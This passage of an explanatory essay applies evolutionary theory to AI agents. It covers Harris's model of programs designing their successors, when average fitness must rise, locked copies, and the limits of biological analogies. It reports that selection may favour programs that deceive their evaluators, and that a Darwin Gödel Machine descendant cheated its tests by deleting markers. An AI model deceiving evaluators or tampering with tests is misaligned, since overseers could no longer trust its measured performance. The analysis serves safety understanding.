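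Müller and colleagues predict that once human control erodes, selfish copying will reliably lead to cheating and parasitism, as it has even in very simple systems. They rely partly on decades of experiments with digital organisms. The evidence from language-model agents is much weaker. Mailboxes spread between agents that OpenAI had launched separately, but the mailboxes probably helped those agents. Chatbot personas may spread through texts users share, but it is unclear whether these texts descend from one another. A better test would compare notes in private memories with notes in shared stores. If the biological reasoning is right, the shared stores should contain more notes that spread well without helping the agents that read them.

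### When programs design their own successors

Notes and adapters usually change an agent a little at a time, but an AI system that designs its successor could produce something entirely different from itself in one step. Harris models this case, which the usual mathematics of evolution is poorly suited to describe.

In biology, a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher says when average fitness must rise. If offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the average changes in each generation by

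Var(*f*) / *f̄*

where *f̄* is the average fitness and Var(*f*) its variance, a measure of how much individuals differ. If half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average rises from 2 to 2.5. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. With many mutations, the theorem no longer applies.

Harris replaces small, roughly reversible mutations with a tree of possible programs. Each program designs successors with fixed probabilities, and those successors design others. There are so many possible programs that a lineage practically never returns to an earlier one. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. They don't control which designs a program proposes.

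Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs just one successor, which is less fit than its designer, so selection has no fitter alternative to favour. Even a capable system may design less fit successors, since a temporary loss of fitness may be a step towards something better, as in the line that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants grows, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but designs only successors with fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.2. A's line is larger at first, but B's overtakes it by the eighth generation and the gap keeps widening. Selection can therefore favour skill at designing successors over skill at the task itself.

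Harris then gives a sufficient condition for fitness to rise to the highest level that the programs can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further copies of itself. Once a good design appears, its locked copies can't drift into something worse. Eventually the locked copies of the best designs make up nearly the whole population. A checkpoint that a developer keeps running unchanged plays a similar role to a locked copy.

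A weaker safeguard, which gives each program only some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, is not enough, because that successor's own successors may be worse. Average fitness can then rise and fall forever, although its long-run geometric average has a lower limit. Even with locked copies, poor programs can keep making up a large share of the population if fitness has no upper limit.

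High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. If 99.9% of a million running programs are close to the maximum fitness, a thousand are not, and one of those might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Selection may also favour harmful traits. In another version of the model, people give more computing power to programs that are more capable and to those that are better at deceiving their evaluators. If the two traits vary independently and their effects on fitness add up, selection maximises both.

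Harris tentatively suggests that developers could reduce selection for deceiving people by basing reproduction on automated tests. Agents can still learn to cheat these tests, as Harris acknowledges. A descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did so by deleting the markers its test relied on.

The model also leaves out much of what makes today's agents resemble corals or bacteria. Its programs don't communicate, merge their code, reuse parts of earlier systems or change their designs in response to one another, so it doesn't cover a note that spreads through a shared library.

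### Where biology is a poor guide

Biological predictions assume that mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. Models of evolution often fix the rate of mutations and the spread of their effects in advance, as *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out. Changes to AI agents usually have an aim, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses that AI systems could therefore improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. The share of useful changes could be far higher than in any organism, but it depends on the model, the task and the measure of success, so it can't be estimated from biology. Changes with an aim can still do harm, as when GPT-5.4 made its memory worse while writing lessons that were meant to be useful.

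Exact copying undermines the prediction that harmful changes accumulate. An asexual lineage such as the dog tumour can't easily recover the genome it had before harmful mutations accumulated, but a developer who has saved an old checkpoint or memory file can restore it years later, as long as someone recognises that the old version was better. If all the copies are identical, selection also has no differences among them to act on.

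Two kinds of merging have opposite effects on a rare variant. Averaging the weights of many instances dilutes a change that only one of them acquired, and it leaves no inherited differences for a 10% copying advantage to act on. But if a developer merges 1,000 memories into one shared library, a note from one agent can reach all of them undiluted in a single step. Sexual reproduction does neither, so predictions about AI systems have to start from how developers combine what the agents have learned.

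Boudry emphasises that people still control reproduction in current methods, and they can also change what they select for. In the company example, a manager who noticed the self-praising note at cycle 50, when about a tenth of the assistants had it, could delete it everywhere the same day. An acquired change in an AI agent may therefore keep its advantage only until someone notices it, whereas a biologist can often treat a mutation's advantage as roughly constant for many generations because natural selection has no such foresight.

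Human choice is still a form of selection, and its results depend on how people judge success. In the simulation of 512 users, an assistant's score depends partly on which other assistants it meets. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* explains that when scores are averaged over only a few groupings, an assistant can score well because it happened to meet the right partners. Averaging over many groupings removes this luck and favours strategies that do well on average against all kinds of partners. A company that copies whichever assistant had the best week is judging by too few results, and may keep copying assistants that were merely lucky for many cycles.
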